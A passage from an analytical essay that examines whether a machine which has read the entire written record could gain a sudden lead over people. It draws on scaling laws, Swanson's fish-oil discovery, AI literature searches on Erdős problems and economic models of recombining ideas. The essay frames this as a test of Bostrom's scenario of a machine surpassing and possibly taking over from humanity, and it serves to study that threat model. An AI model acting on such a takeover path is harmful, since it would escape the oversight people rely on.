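Researchers can estimate how much a model gains from additional text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their results to this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict writing perfectly. The constants A, B, a and b set how much error comes from limited size and limited text, and how quickly each part shrinks as N and D grow.

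The last term, B/D^b, is the part due to limited text. The original paper gives B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data points from a graph in the original paper, found that the published constants fitted them poorly, and estimated B = 2,085 and b = 0.366.

| Training tokens | Error from limited text, original fit | Error from limited text, corrected fit |
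|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ (a billion) | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 10¹³ (ten trillion) | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Under the corrected fit, each hundredfold increase in text divides this part of the error by about 5.4. The first increase in the table multiplies the probability that the model gives to the right token by about 2.4, on a geometric average, and the second multiplies it by less than 1.2. The formula has no point at which additional text suddenly starts to help, and more than four-fifths of the total improvement comes from the first 1% of the text.

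The experiments covered roughly 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so the first and last rows of the table are extrapolations. Prediction error is also not the same as ability. Some skills may appear abruptly while the error falls smoothly, though researchers dispute whether such "emergent abilities" are real.

The formula also covers the case where a larger model rereads the same text. If the model grows from a billion weights to a hundred billion, the term A/N^a falls from about 0.36 to 0.07 under the corrected fit. Larger models thus get more out of the same pages, which is the kind of gain Bostrom described with his undigested library. This gain, too, increases smoothly with size.

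A developer could still produce a jump on purpose by training a large model on only a billion tokens and later on ten trillion over two months. At the growth rate from GPT-3 to Qwen3, that increase in text would normally take between nine and ten years. Measured against the model's own record, the jump would fall just short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. The model would only be catching up with other developers' models, which had been trained on more text in the meantime.

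### Capability over the same years

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one scale, so it can compare models evaluated on different sets of tests. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 and o1, from December 2024, at 142.3. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra puts that model at 167.

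Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. If the earlier rate had continued from GPT-4's release, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 154. The actual score is 13 points higher, or less than two years ahead of the old trend. A ten-year discontinuity would require a single model to beat the trend by about 80 points, nearly twice the total rise since GPT-4. The pattern looks like a lasting increase in the growth rate, although an index that averages many tests could hide abrupt gains in particular skills. The index also starts too late to show what happened when models first learned to understand a paragraph.

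Epoch notes that the faster growth roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering, and does not attribute the change to a larger supply of text. The timing is not conclusive. Epoch estimates that the turning point came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model and the same month that Llama 3 appeared, with more than seven times as much training text as Llama 2. If reasoning training is the main cause, the fastest progress of these years came from training models to make better use of text they had already been trained on.

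## How much unnoticed knowledge the written record holds

A machine that has read everything can know more than humanity only if the record contains something that people have missed. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik doubts that it contains much. He points out that humanity as a whole has already read most of the internet and "indeed, has written it". The exceptions he allows are automatically generated text and long streams of numerical data, but he expects little insight from simply reading either. Getting more out of them would take statistical software, which he assumes people would have been running well before any machine learned to read.

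Tomasik concludes that reading alone wouldn't make a machine powerful enough to take over the world. Bostrom's machine doesn't need that much power in its first few weeks, but to surpass the specialists in each field it has to reach conclusions that none of them has reached.

Such conclusions can exist even if people have read every page. One researcher may know that A causes B and another that B causes C, while nobody knows both. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published findings that nobody has put together. He also meant cases such as a published result that refutes a published theory without anyone noticing, or several weak tests that would be strong evidence if someone collected them. No single person has read all of this work, although Tomasik is right that humanity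 collectively has.

### Why specialists miss each other's findings

The economist Benjamin Jones gave one explanation in "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'" (2009). Researchers have to learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it, and there is more to learn as the field grows. They can study for longer or specialize more narrowly. Jones found signs of both in US patent records. The age of inventors at their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years a decade, and inventors were becoming less likely to move between fields. Teams were also growing, by about 17% a decade.

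Suppose a field's knowledge doubles every twenty years and a student can learn only a fixed amount. If students could once learn the whole field, sixty years later they can learn an eighth of it. The field then needs at least eight kinds of specialist. Eight specialties form 28 pairs, and a connection between any pair can go unnoticed. Teams find some of these connections, but people usually form a team because they already suspect their subjects are related.

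Search tools have the same weakness, because a researcher has to know what to search for. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, warn that researchers risk overlooking relevant work, repeating it, or considering it only after a long delay. The search engine they used for their survey indexes more than 250 million publications. Someone who read ten a day for forty years would cover less than 0.06% of them.

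Anders Sandberg, whom Tomasik quotes, treats specialisation as a reason to doubt sudden leaps. A project that needs know-how from many areas has to employ many specialists, so a small group can't get far ahead in every area. This is a good argument about groups of people, but it applies less well to a machine that holds what all the specialists have published, although it would still lack whatever they never wrote down.

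### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's main example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes contract too strongly in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb. He compared two groups of articles. One group reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to contract. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome also tended to have viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily. The two groups hardly cited each other. In 1986 Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, having found no publication that had already done so.

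Later researchers call this the A-B-C pattern. A (fish oil) changes B (properties of the blood and blood vessels), B is linked to C (Raynaud's syndrome), and nobody has published a connection between A and C. The pattern produces only a hypothesis, because either link can be too weak to matter. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to help, or viscous blood might accompany the condition without contributing to it.

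In 1989, DiGiacomo and colleagues published a clinical trial of fish oil for Raynaud's. They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks, without telling patients or doctors who was taking which, and exposed the patients to cold before and during the treatment. After six weeks, the median time before an attack had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47 in those taking fish oil. Among patients with primary Raynaud's (the form not caused by another disease) who had an attack in the first cold test, 5 of the 11 taking fish oil later had a test without one, compared with 1 of the 9 taking olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease didn't benefit.

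The trial supported Swanson, but not very strongly. Even if fish oil made no difference, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to it about one time in eight.

Swanson's second well-known case had a more mixed outcome. In 1988 he described eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine. Two trials published in 1996 tested whether magnesium helped. In one, with 81 patients, attack frequency fell by about 42% with magnesium and by about 16% with a placebo. The other found no benefit, and its organisers stopped it after 69 patients.

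Few connections found this way were clinically tested in the decades that followed. Developers of new search programs often measured them by whether they could rediscover the fish oil and magnesium connections. He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, observe that such programs often struggle with the size of the modern literature and tend to produce ranked lists of candidate connections rather than a clear hypothesis that a researcher could act on. The small number of confirmed cases may therefore mean that the record holds few valuable connections, or only that few candidates have been checked because checking them costs too much.

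### Predicting later findings from earlier text

Researchers can test a program without running new experiments by giving it only text from before a certain date and comparing its predictions with what people later published. The result is informative only if the program had no access to the answers.

In an early large test in materials science, Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) ran a simple program on about 3.3 million abstracts. The program represented each word by a list of 200 numbers, adjusted so that words used in similar contexts got similar lists. The researchers ranked materials by how similar their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. A material could rank highly even if no abstract mentioned it together with that word.

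To test the rankings, they trained separate versions of the program on the abstracts available at 18 dates. A material in the top 50 predictions was about eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years as a random material from the same abstracts. It was only about three times as likely when compared with random materials whose computed electronic properties made them at least plausible candidates. This comparison is fairer, because a specialist would not have considered most of the materials it leaves out.

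These versions of the program had no access to the answers, because each was trained only on text from before its cutoff date. But the test measured whether researchers would study a material, not whether it would work well, so a program could do well partly by detecting which kinds of material were becoming popular.

A stricter test of Swanson's idea would be to train a modern language model only on text from before 1986 and then ask it about Raynaud's syndrome. But language models need far more text than Tshitoyan's program did, and they get most of it from the web, which a 1986 cut-off would exclude. If the model failed to suggest fish oil, it would be hard to tell whether the conclusion couldn't be drawn from the older text or the model had just learned too little to understand that text.

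He-Yueya and colleagues instead gave existing models a narrower task. They collected 17,839 papers from an online preprint archive, in fields from economics to physics. For each one, a Gemini model identified and summarised two earlier papers whose ideas the later paper had combined. The model under test saw only the two summaries and had to state the later paper's main idea. Another Gemini model scored the answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea. Two doctoral students also rated 60 of the answers, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the Gemini model's scores.

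Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights, scored 4.75, and Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger one, scored 4.43, so size didn't help. The researchers then trained the small model further by reinforcement learning on 10,335 examples from papers about language processing published before July 2023, rewarding answers that came close to the real ideas. The resulting model, GIANTS-4B, scored 5.97 on 7,504 papers from all the fields, published after that date. The training helped even in fields it didn't cover. Under the scoring guide, a 5 or 6 means a partial overlap that misses at least one core mechanism or gets the assumptions wrong, so even the best model usually got only part of the idea.

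The date in this experiment applies only to the extra training. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so its original training text may include some of the later papers, and the study reports no check for this. The models without the extra training scored low, which suggests that they weren't simply repeating memorized papers. But the extra training could have taught GIANTS-4B to make better use of memorized papers, as well as to combine ideas. A test using only papers that appeared after all the models' training ended would settle the question.

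Someone who already knew the later paper picked the two earlier ones, which is a more serious limitation for the reading argument. Swanson had no such help, and much of his achievement was recognizing that articles about fish oil were relevant to articles about cold fingers. A machine with the whole written record would also have to find such connections without help.

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a system that finds up to 100 papers on a given research topic, extracts their results and uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to write theories that account for them. Each theory contains one or more laws, such as a claim that one thing increases another under certain conditions. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote theories on the same topics from memory. All the topics came from artificial intelligence and language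 processing, and Theorizer drew on 13,744 papers in total.

The researchers asked for some theories that were likely to be accurate and others that were new. Another model worked out an average of about five predictions from each law and looked for evidence in 4,554 papers published between July and December 2025.

| Aim | Source of the laws | Share of the evidence that supported the predictions | Laws with any evidence for or against |
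|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 51% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% |
| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 16% |

When the aim was accuracy, access to the papers made almost no difference, because the model could already make safe predictions about its own field from memory. When the aim was novelty, the papers nearly doubled the share of supporting evidence, though these figures come from only 34 laws written from memory and 121 based on papers. The model was also overconfident about the novel laws it based on papers, giving them a 76% chance of being true when the later evidence supported 61%.

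Leakage is less of a worry here, because GPT-4.1's training reportedly ended in June 2024, a year before the test papers began to appear. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because Theorizer could also use papers from the year after the model's training ended. Some of its advantage may therefore come from newer facts rather than from combining old ones. The novelty test also checked each law only against the 70 or so papers retrieved for its topic, so a law that counted as new could already have appeared in a paper outside that set.

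### How large a backlog could be

Dated tests can check a prediction only if someone later published on the same question, so they mostly measure conclusions that researchers were about to reach anyway. They can't check conclusions that nobody went on to reach, which matters a good deal for the first premise.

The size of the jump depends on how long possible combinations of published findings go unnoticed. Suppose a fraction f of each year's discoveries comes from combining findings that were already in print, and each combination is available for an average of w years before someone makes it. At any moment, the number not yet made is f × w times a year's discoveries. If f is a third and w is three years, a machine that made all of these combinations at once would gain one year of scientific progress. If w is thirty years, it would gain ten.

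The calculation assumes that all discoveries are equally valuable and occur at a steady rate. It also leaves out conclusions that people would never have reached without the machine, which could add any amount to the total. But it shows that a model's skill at anticipating next year's papers is weak evidence of a large backlog. Reading could produce a big jump only if much of the useful material had gone unnoticed for a long time.

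### Old answers to open problems

Mathematics offers an unusually good measure of how long results can go unnoticed. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems listed were marked open. According to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), this means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Because the problems and their solutions are scattered across many sources, a problem may be marked open decades after someone solved it.

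Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT for literature searches. According to Scientific American, he entered one of the problems and it "just told me there was a reference". He then joined Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI, and they used it to find published solutions to nine more. They also found partial results on ten others and a misprint in the statement of another problem.

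eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that in October 2025 Sellke posted about this search, saying GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced in a post he later deleted that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers he hadn't known about that solved the problems. The Decoder reported that "open" on Bloom's website means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

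Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. GPT-5 had proved nothing, but Olson undersells the search, since people who knew the subject had looked for the same papers without success. Finding a forgotten proof is also more relevant to the reading argument than producing a new one, as Weil claimed GPT-5 had, because it is evidence that the record contains answers experts have overlooked. A new proof would have been evidence of mathematical ability.

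In a larger search in January 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems marked open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). They used the model to discard most of the unsuccessful attempts and had experts examine the rest. The team settled 13 problems. Eight already had published solutions, and the other five received proofs that appeared to be new. The team had at first counted another proof as new, then reclassified it as a rediscovery.

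Each of these searches found old solutions to between 1% and 2% of the open problems. The total grew as more people searched. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems from open to solved since October 2025, mostly through literature search. If literature search accounted for more than fifty of these, at least 7% of the problems marked open in October already had a published answer.

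Some of the old solutions were in places where a specialist might not think to look. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of problem 397, one of several that GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for in January 2026. The problem turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Supposedly open problems outside Erdős's list have also turned out to be solved already. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to drop a problem taken from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory, because the answer was already in the literature.

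In cases like problem 397, nobody can easily tell whether the model worked out the proof or absorbed it in training. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism". It would spoil a test of original mathematics, just as leaked answers spoil a test of prediction, but it would count as a success for the reading argument. A machine that read a forgotten solution and produced it years later, when someone asked the right question, would be doing what Bostrom's machine is supposed to do, even if it couldn't name the source.

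A forgotten solution is still a weaker case than undiscovered public knowledge in Swanson's sense, because somebody had already drawn the conclusion and written it down. A good enough index would have recovered it, whereas the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome needed a reader who could put two findings together. Scientific American also reports that in many cases language models have pieced together existing theorems, which is closer to what Swanson did. Terence Tao, the mathematician who started a public record of AI contributions to Erdős's problems, similarly says that the AI solved problem 728 with existing methods, and that people later found similar results by similar methods, though not the result itself.

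It's also doubtful that these results were worth much to anyone. According to The Decoder, Tao warns that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem that has been on the list for fifty years may have had no one working on it for most of that time. Feng and colleagues similarly conclude that the problems they settled had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

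In mathematics and well beyond it, an answer is probably more likely to stay hidden if few people are looking for it, and people search hardest for the results they most want. A machine could therefore find an enormous number of unnoticed results and gain much less from them than you would expect from their number. But the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome shows that valuable results can go unnoticed too. Raynaud's is common, and doctors had good reason to want a cheap treatment, but they missed the connection because the evidence for it was in articles they had no reason to read.

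## What it costs to connect facts, and what the connections yield

A language model trained on the medical literature has read both the articles on fish oil and those on Raynaud's syndrome. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see that this pointed to a cure. Models have since contributed to new results, especially in mathematics, so the premise of his question no longer holds. The answers are still useful because the people who gave them disagreed about what a machine needs besides having read everything.

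### Why models that had read so much found so little

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen answered, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He repeated this in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, but by then he was less sure. Tens of millions of people had been questioning chatbots for two years, and some must have asked about treatments for a disease. If the models could produce such connections on request, a few should have turned up.

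*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, suggests that models discover little because they don't think unless someone prompts them. People go on combining old memories while they rest or sleep, and occasionally one of the combinations produces an idea. A chatbot does nothing between questions. Its weights also stay fixed after training, so it can't build on a good idea it had last week.

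Gwern proposes a loop that would run in the background. A program draws two facts at random from a store and prompts a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious. Another model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best results to the store, where later draws can pair them with other facts. The loop tries only pairs, but it can connect three facts if two of them first make a combination worth keeping. It relies on ideas being easier to judge than to come up with.

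Gwern offers the loop as an illustration and does not report testing it. Readers who discussed *LLM Daydreaming* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much there was to explain. One cited an anecdote about a model that had solved a step in a chemical synthesis, and another called such examples "pretty weak".

Thomas Wolf (2025), in *The Einstein AI model*, is more pessimistic. Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, was an excellent student but, by his own account, a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks models have the same weakness. They fill in gaps between things people already know, while a real breakthrough, such as Copernicus's claim that the earth orbits the sun, contradicts what the books agree on.

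Copernicus fits this objection better than some of Wolf's other examples. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who turned a bacterial immune system into a tool for editing genes, saw a new use for something biologists already accepted. Swanson's suggestion about fish oil was a connection of the same kind. Wolf also counts linking unrelated fields of mathematics as a breakthrough. A machine could therefore make discoveries that would impress him without contradicting the textbooks, if it connected the right two ideas.

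### The price of comparing everything

The work of reading a collection of papers grows in proportion to its size, but comparing every paper with every other takes work that grows with the square. Ten million papers of 10,000 tokens each come to 100 billion tokens, a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The same papers form about 50 trillion pairs. If a model could judge each pair for one cent, judging them all would cost about $500 billion.

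A filter that kept one pair in a million would leave 50 million pairs and reduce the cost to $500,000, plus the cost of running the filter, which can be tiny. If each paper is represented by a list of 200 numbers, as each word was in the materials-science program that Tshitoyan's team built, comparing two papers takes about 400 operations. A processor that does a hundred trillion operations a second would compare all 50 trillion pairs in about three minutes.

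But this kind of filter keeps papers that resemble each other, which are the ones specialists are most likely to have compared already. Gwern suspects that the most valuable connections may be the most distant ones, in which case the filter would discard them. A small language model could look for less obvious links, but even at a thousandth of a cent per pair, it would add $500 million to the cost.

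Mistakes in filtering can cost more than the filtering itself. Suppose one pair in ten billion is worth finding, or 5,000 in all, and the filter keeps 4,000 of them among the 50 million pairs it passes. If the one-cent check then accepts all 4,000 along with 1% of the worthless pairs, it produces about half a million false leads, or 125 for every real one. Testing everything it accepts at $10,000 an experiment would cost about $5 billion. If the check accepted only one worthless pair in 10,000, the experiments would cost about $90 million.

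Some of the leads that survive would be true but interest no one. Chaining well-known facts into a correct new one isn't very hard, according to RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025). Finding one that is interesting and important is much harder, and researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. A filter therefore has to predict what people will value as well as what is true.

These sums make Cowen's answer look better. Someone who asks about one paper's findings has already chosen one of the two papers in each pair, so the model has only ten million pairs to consider, at a cost of $100,000 without any filter. Gwern's loop has no question to start from. He guesses that daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use. On that guess, a company that spent $1 billion a year on answering its users could spend up to $20 billion a year on daydreaming. At one cent a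 pair, that would cover 4% of the pairs among ten million papers. If one pair in ten billion is valuable, those would include about 200 valuable pairs, at $100 million each.

Some evidence suggests that the amount spent on searching matters. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, considers why AI has sped up some fields more than others. One candidate explanation is that the unusually fast growth in discoveries of software vulnerabilities simply reflects how much money people have spent looking for them. But METR also cites a January 2026 paper by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR finds it puzzling that this hasn't led to much faster progress overall.

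In both cases a computer can usually check a proposed answer, by running the attack or computing the score, so the searcher doesn't need a clever filter. Few answers in medicine can be checked that way, and Swanson's suggestion about fish oil needed a clinical trial.

Larger combinations quickly become unaffordable. Ten million papers form about 1.7 × 10²⁰ groups of three, and a filter that kept only one in a million would still leave a bill of $1.7 trillion. Gwern's method of building triples from pairs avoids most of this expense, but it would miss any discovery in which no pair of the three facts looks interesting by itself.

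### How much better the best idea gets

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to explain long-run growth. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. Each success adds to the stock of ideas available to combine. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that this process grows slowly until it explodes. Its example starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred gives a usable new idea and people try every new pair once in each round, the stock grows from 100 to about 150, 212, 324, 624 and then 2,044 over five rounds.

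The explosion depends on people being able to try all the pairs. If they can try only 10,000 in a round, their gain soon levels off at 100 ideas a round. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones, not our ability to come up with them. On this view, a machine that had read everything would gain little from the reading itself. It could still start an explosion if it were much better than people at trying combinations.

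Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) models how much trying more combinations helps. It treats the value of each combination as an independent random draw and assumes that only the best one matters. After K tries, the expected number of combinations worth more than x is K times the chance that a given combination is. The best find will usually be close to the value of x at which this expected number equals one.

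The gain from trying more combinations of facts depends on the upper tail of the distribution of their value, which describes how quickly very good ideas become rare. If the tail is exponential, the chance that a combination's value exceeds x is e^(−x/s), where s sets the scale, and the best of K combinations has a value of about s × ln K. Multiplying K by a million then adds about 14s, however many combinations people had already tried. If the tail follows a power law, the chance is x^(−b), and the best value is about K^(1/b). If b is 2, multiplying K by a million multiplies the best value by 1,000.

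In the table, people have tried a million combinations and a machine then tries a trillion. The table includes two more distributions that Jones discusses: the normal, or bell curve, and the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Each distribution's values are in its own units, so only the last two columns can be compared between rows. The last column shows how long the same gain would take at 2% a year.

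| Upper tail | Best of a million | Best of a trillion | Improvement | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8 | 7.0 | 1.5 times | 20 |
| Exponential | 13.8 | 27.6 | 2 times | 35 |
| Lognormal | 116 | 1,135 | 10 times | 115 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 350 |

All four gains would count as a discontinuity of more than ten years if the machine made them in a few weeks. But a million is a small number of combinations for all of humanity to have tried. In Jones's model, people evaluate every combination of the ingredients they know, so a thousand ingredients give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and ln K is about 693. A millionfold increase in combinations adds about 14 to ln K, which improves the best find by 2%, or one year of progress. A machine would gain as much by adding 20 ingredients, because that multiplies the combinations by 2²⁰, or about a million.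 With a power-law tail, the millionfold increase would still equal 350 years of progress.

So the case for a jump is strong if the values of ideas follow a power law. If their distribution has a thin tail, the case depends heavily on how much of the search people have already done.

Jones argues that people could have evaluated 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations because most of them take no time to reject. According to an anecdote he repeats, when Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that sterile combinations never enter an inventor's mind. If they are right, human experts already filter combinations very well, and a machine that checks a trillion pairs one by one may have a much smaller lead over them than one would expect from the number of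 pairs.

The assumption of independent draws probably also overstates what the machine would gain. Recipes that share many ingredients tend to be good or bad together, so a million variations on chicken ice cream amount to far fewer than a million independent tries. Jones leaves correlation to later work, though he expects his results to hold if there is some.

### Which tail the evidence favours

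Jones tests the two kinds of tail by counting patents. With either tail, the next idea has about a 1/K chance of beating the best of K earlier ones. In a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum, the number of tries grows at a steady rate and values follow a power law. The number of record-breaking ideas per year then stays constant, and each is a large enough improvement to keep the economy growing. With a thin tail, each record beats the last by only a little, so steady growth needs a rising number of records each year.

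For a long time, patent counts fit Kortum's model. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the US patent office granted 390,000 in total. Jones notes that under Kortum's model, such a rise would imply that economic growth had become eight times as fast, which it hasn't.

Patents are easier to compare in number than in substance, because changes in the law may have altered what a patent represents. Jones therefore also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and are related to later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it changed little between 1950 and 1980. Between 1950 and 2002 it grew by 3.9% a year, or 2.0% without computers and electronics. The number of academic publications has grown by between 3.3% and 4.4% a year since 1970, depending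 on the source.

Jones concludes that thin tails fit the data better, but concedes that nobody has a solid measure of innovation. Publication counts seem the weakest of his evidence, since academics have reasons to publish more papers even without more ideas. Wolf would presumably expect a heavier tail, because he believes that one or two paradigm shifts a year account for most scientific progress and the rest is "mostly noise". He offers no measurements. If he is right, one extra paradigm shift would be worth more than many routine connections.

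### Discoveries and falsehoods

Until someone tests a new connection, a model can only use what it has read to estimate whether the connection is true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to work out how many discoveries such estimates can yield, and how many falsehoods come with them.

They build on a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about why language models make false statements. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 documents with one true statement in each, and 200 of the statements occur only once. A method I. J. Good published in 1953 uses the share of one-off statements, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next document contains something new. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements really occur, will then devote about 20% of its output to statements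 it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, so nearly all of that 20% would be false and the model would produce almost no new true statements.

Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They separate a frontier of statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle, such as the idea that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, from a far larger number of arbitrary statements, nearly all of them false. If the frontier statements that a model produces have an average probability p of being true, the model makes on average p/(1 − p) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at p = 0.5, and one per 19 falsehoods at p = 0.05. If each test costs $10,000, a discovery costs $20,000 at p =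 0.5 and $200,000 at p = 0.05.

A model can improve its ratio by sticking to safer statements, but those are closer to what people already know. Better training can't get around this tradeoff, because the theorem applies to any way of learning from the same text. Running experiments can get around it by providing new evidence.

The researchers also put limits on how much of a model's output can consist of discoveries. Leaving out some terms that are small when there is enough training text and false statements greatly outnumber true ones, the expected share lies between these two values:

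α(1 − r)(m − c) and β(m + c)

Here m is the share of training documents whose statement occurs only once, and c is the model's calibration error. Every frontier statement has a probability of being true between α and β, and r is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With m = 0.2, c = 0, α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and r = 0.5, discoveries make up between 0.5% and 2% of the output. A larger m raises both limits, because when more statements occur only once, the training text probably covers less of the subject.

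Nobody knows α or β for a real science, as the researchers acknowledge. The theory also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, which is not true of the written record. More awkwardly for the reading argument, the theory counts a statement as known if the text already settles its truth, even if nobody has noticed it. A theorem that follows strictly from published ones is therefore not a discovery, whereas Swanson's hypotheses are, because they could have turned out to be wrong.

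The experiments test whether more one-off facts lead to more discoveries. In the materials task, a model receives a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a view of the crystal structure with its composition hidden, and must name the exact formula. The researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on materials from a November 2024 copy of a public database, then tested the models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. Both models' original training had ended by August 2024.

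A one-off fact in this task is a combination of elements that occurs only once among the training examples. The researchers varied the share of such examples from none to all, keeping the total number of examples the same. The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b after training that included worked reasoning from a stronger model. Success means that at least one of 16 attempts gave the right formula.

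| Share of one-off examples | Success with the crystal structure | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain of 6.5 points in the main version is well outside the margin of error, but it isn't large for a change from none to all. Most of the gain comes in the second half of that range. Both models improved this way with either one attempt or 16. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on withheld materials from the older copy of the database, one-off examples increased both its falsehoods and its discoveries, as the theory predicts.

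In the genomics task, the model proposes a single change to a 200-base stretch of DNA to make it produce a specified pattern of gene activity in three kinds of cell. A training sequence counts as one-off if no other overlaps with it by more than 150 bases. Here too, discoveries rose steadily with the share of one-off examples. This test simulates discovery a little less well, because the researchers withheld random examples from one dataset instead of waiting for new ones, although the dataset came out after both models' original training had ended.

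More varied examples might explain the results just as well, so the team repeated the materials experiment with the number of different element combinations fixed, and discoveries still rose. The effect disappeared when the model went over the same examples three or five times, which made it worse calibrated when there were many one-off examples. More time to reason raised the success rate at every level but didn't remove the effect.

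Both tasks are much narrower than anything Swanson did. The researchers tell the model which elements to use and what properties the answer should have, all taken from a real material. A model trained entirely on one-off examples found the formula 27.8% of the time with all these details and 13.9% with only the elements. The rate was 56.4% when the researchers supplied half of a worked solution, written by a model that had seen the answer. The scoring is strict, though, because a different material that met all the requirements would count as a failure.

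The most discouraging result for Bostrom's machine is that training on one field did little to help with another. The researchers trained a model on materials and DNA together, and it generally discovered more materials when more of the DNA examples were one-off, though the rise was uneven. At best, it did slightly better than a model trained on materials alone. A model trained for the task only on DNA found far fewer materials, and a larger share of one-off DNA examples did not help it.

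## Whether a machine that has stored a text can use it

A language model can recite a sentence and still be unable to use the fact in it. Suppose its training text includes an article with the sentence "Ilse Kestrin first made dorvane in 1931" and a separate manual that lists dorvane as a rust protection. (The chemist and the compound are fictional.) The prompts below test four things the model might have learned from these documents.

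| Ability | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sentence | "Ilse Kestrin first made..." | dorvane |
| Answering a reworded question | "Which compound is Kestrin known for?" | dorvane |
| Using the fact in reverse | "Who discovered dorvane?" | Ilse Kestrin |
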